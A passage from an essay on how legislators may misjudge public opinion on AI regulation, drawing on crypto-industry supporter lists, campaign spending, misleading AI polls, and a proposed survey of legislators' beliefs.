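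That effect doesn't require anyone to be fooled. A legislator may privately doubt that many people choose candidates based on cryptocurrency and still use the list to describe a vote for the industry as a vote for constituents. In 2017, broadband companies wanted their fake comments to give the regulator the same kind of cover. In either case, exposing the inflated support might embarrass the official without changing the decision.

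It is also hard to separate the effect of the supporter list from the effect of campaign money. Coinbase was one of the largest donors to Fairshake, the super PAC that helped make crypto the biggest industry spender in the 2024 general election. Transformer describes the two organisations as formally unconnected but often working in alignment. A legislator who became friendlier to crypto that year may have believed that many voters cared about it, or may have feared millions of dollars of hostile adverts. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to compare legislators whose districts had long supporter lists and no Fairshake spending with those whose districts had short lists and Fairshake spending. Transformer's account is based on how politicians and journalists talked, not on any measurement of what legislators believed.

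Chris Lehane, whom many credit with designing the crypto strategy, is now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, but that doesn't show that OpenAI was involved in Build American AI's similar list.

### Two ways to be wrong about AI

Officials could underestimate public demand for AI rules because they hear more from well-funded organisations than from the public. AI regulation resembles background checks, the issue on which politicians misjudged public opinion most, in that a large majority supports it and well-funded organisations oppose it. Congressional staff who relied more on business groups judged their constituents' views less accurately, and AI companies have the money to contact staff often.

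AI differs from guns in that gun owners phone their representatives, and many feel strongly, while there is little sign that the few voters who oppose AI rules are contacting theirs in large numbers. If politicians misjudged public opinion on background checks mainly because of who called, they may judge opinion on AI more accurately, but they may do just as badly if the main cause was lobbyists and donors.

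Officials could also overrate demand for AI safety rules because campaigners cite general polls about AI as evidence of support for those rules. The Center for AI Policy's *When polling is ahead of politicians* compared AI safety legislation to causes such as marijuana legalization, which had majority support years before politicians acted. Its evidence included a survey by KPMG and the University of Queensland about trust in AI in general and in health care, public safety, hiring and shopping recommendations.

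Headlines from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) can mislead more mildly. Its *New Polling* announced that an "overwhelming majority" of voters in closely fought races wanted AI safety regulation. In the Senate races, this claim was based on 81% of voters favoring guardrails and 6% favoring no regulation. A senator who read only the headline wouldn't learn how those voters felt about any particular safety rule.

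Letters seem less likely than polls to cause this error. If staffers treat real mail as they treated the imaginary letters, they already discount messages from members of nonprofit groups, who send most of the mail that safety campaigns generate.

The same official can underestimate how many parents want rules for chatbots and overestimate how many voters want a licensing system for the largest models. Evidence about "AI regulation" in general would hide this, because the two errors would partly cancel out.

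To find out, researchers could ask legislators and their senior staff what share of their constituents want more regulation of AI, what share favor mandatory testing of the most advanced models even if it delays them, and what share would change their vote over the issue. A large survey asking the public for its own views on these questions would estimate the actual shares in each state or district. Legislators and staff could spread tokens across ranges of percentages instead of giving a single number, so that researchers don't mistake a hurried answer for a real misjudgment.

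Officials might also change their minds if they saw the results. In an experiment in *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*, 534 state legislators greatly overestimated how hostile and undemocratic the other party's voters were. Those who received accurate figures then reported less support for undemocratic practices. The experiment didn't measure how legislators voted, though, and they may hold firmer views on a bill that donors care about.
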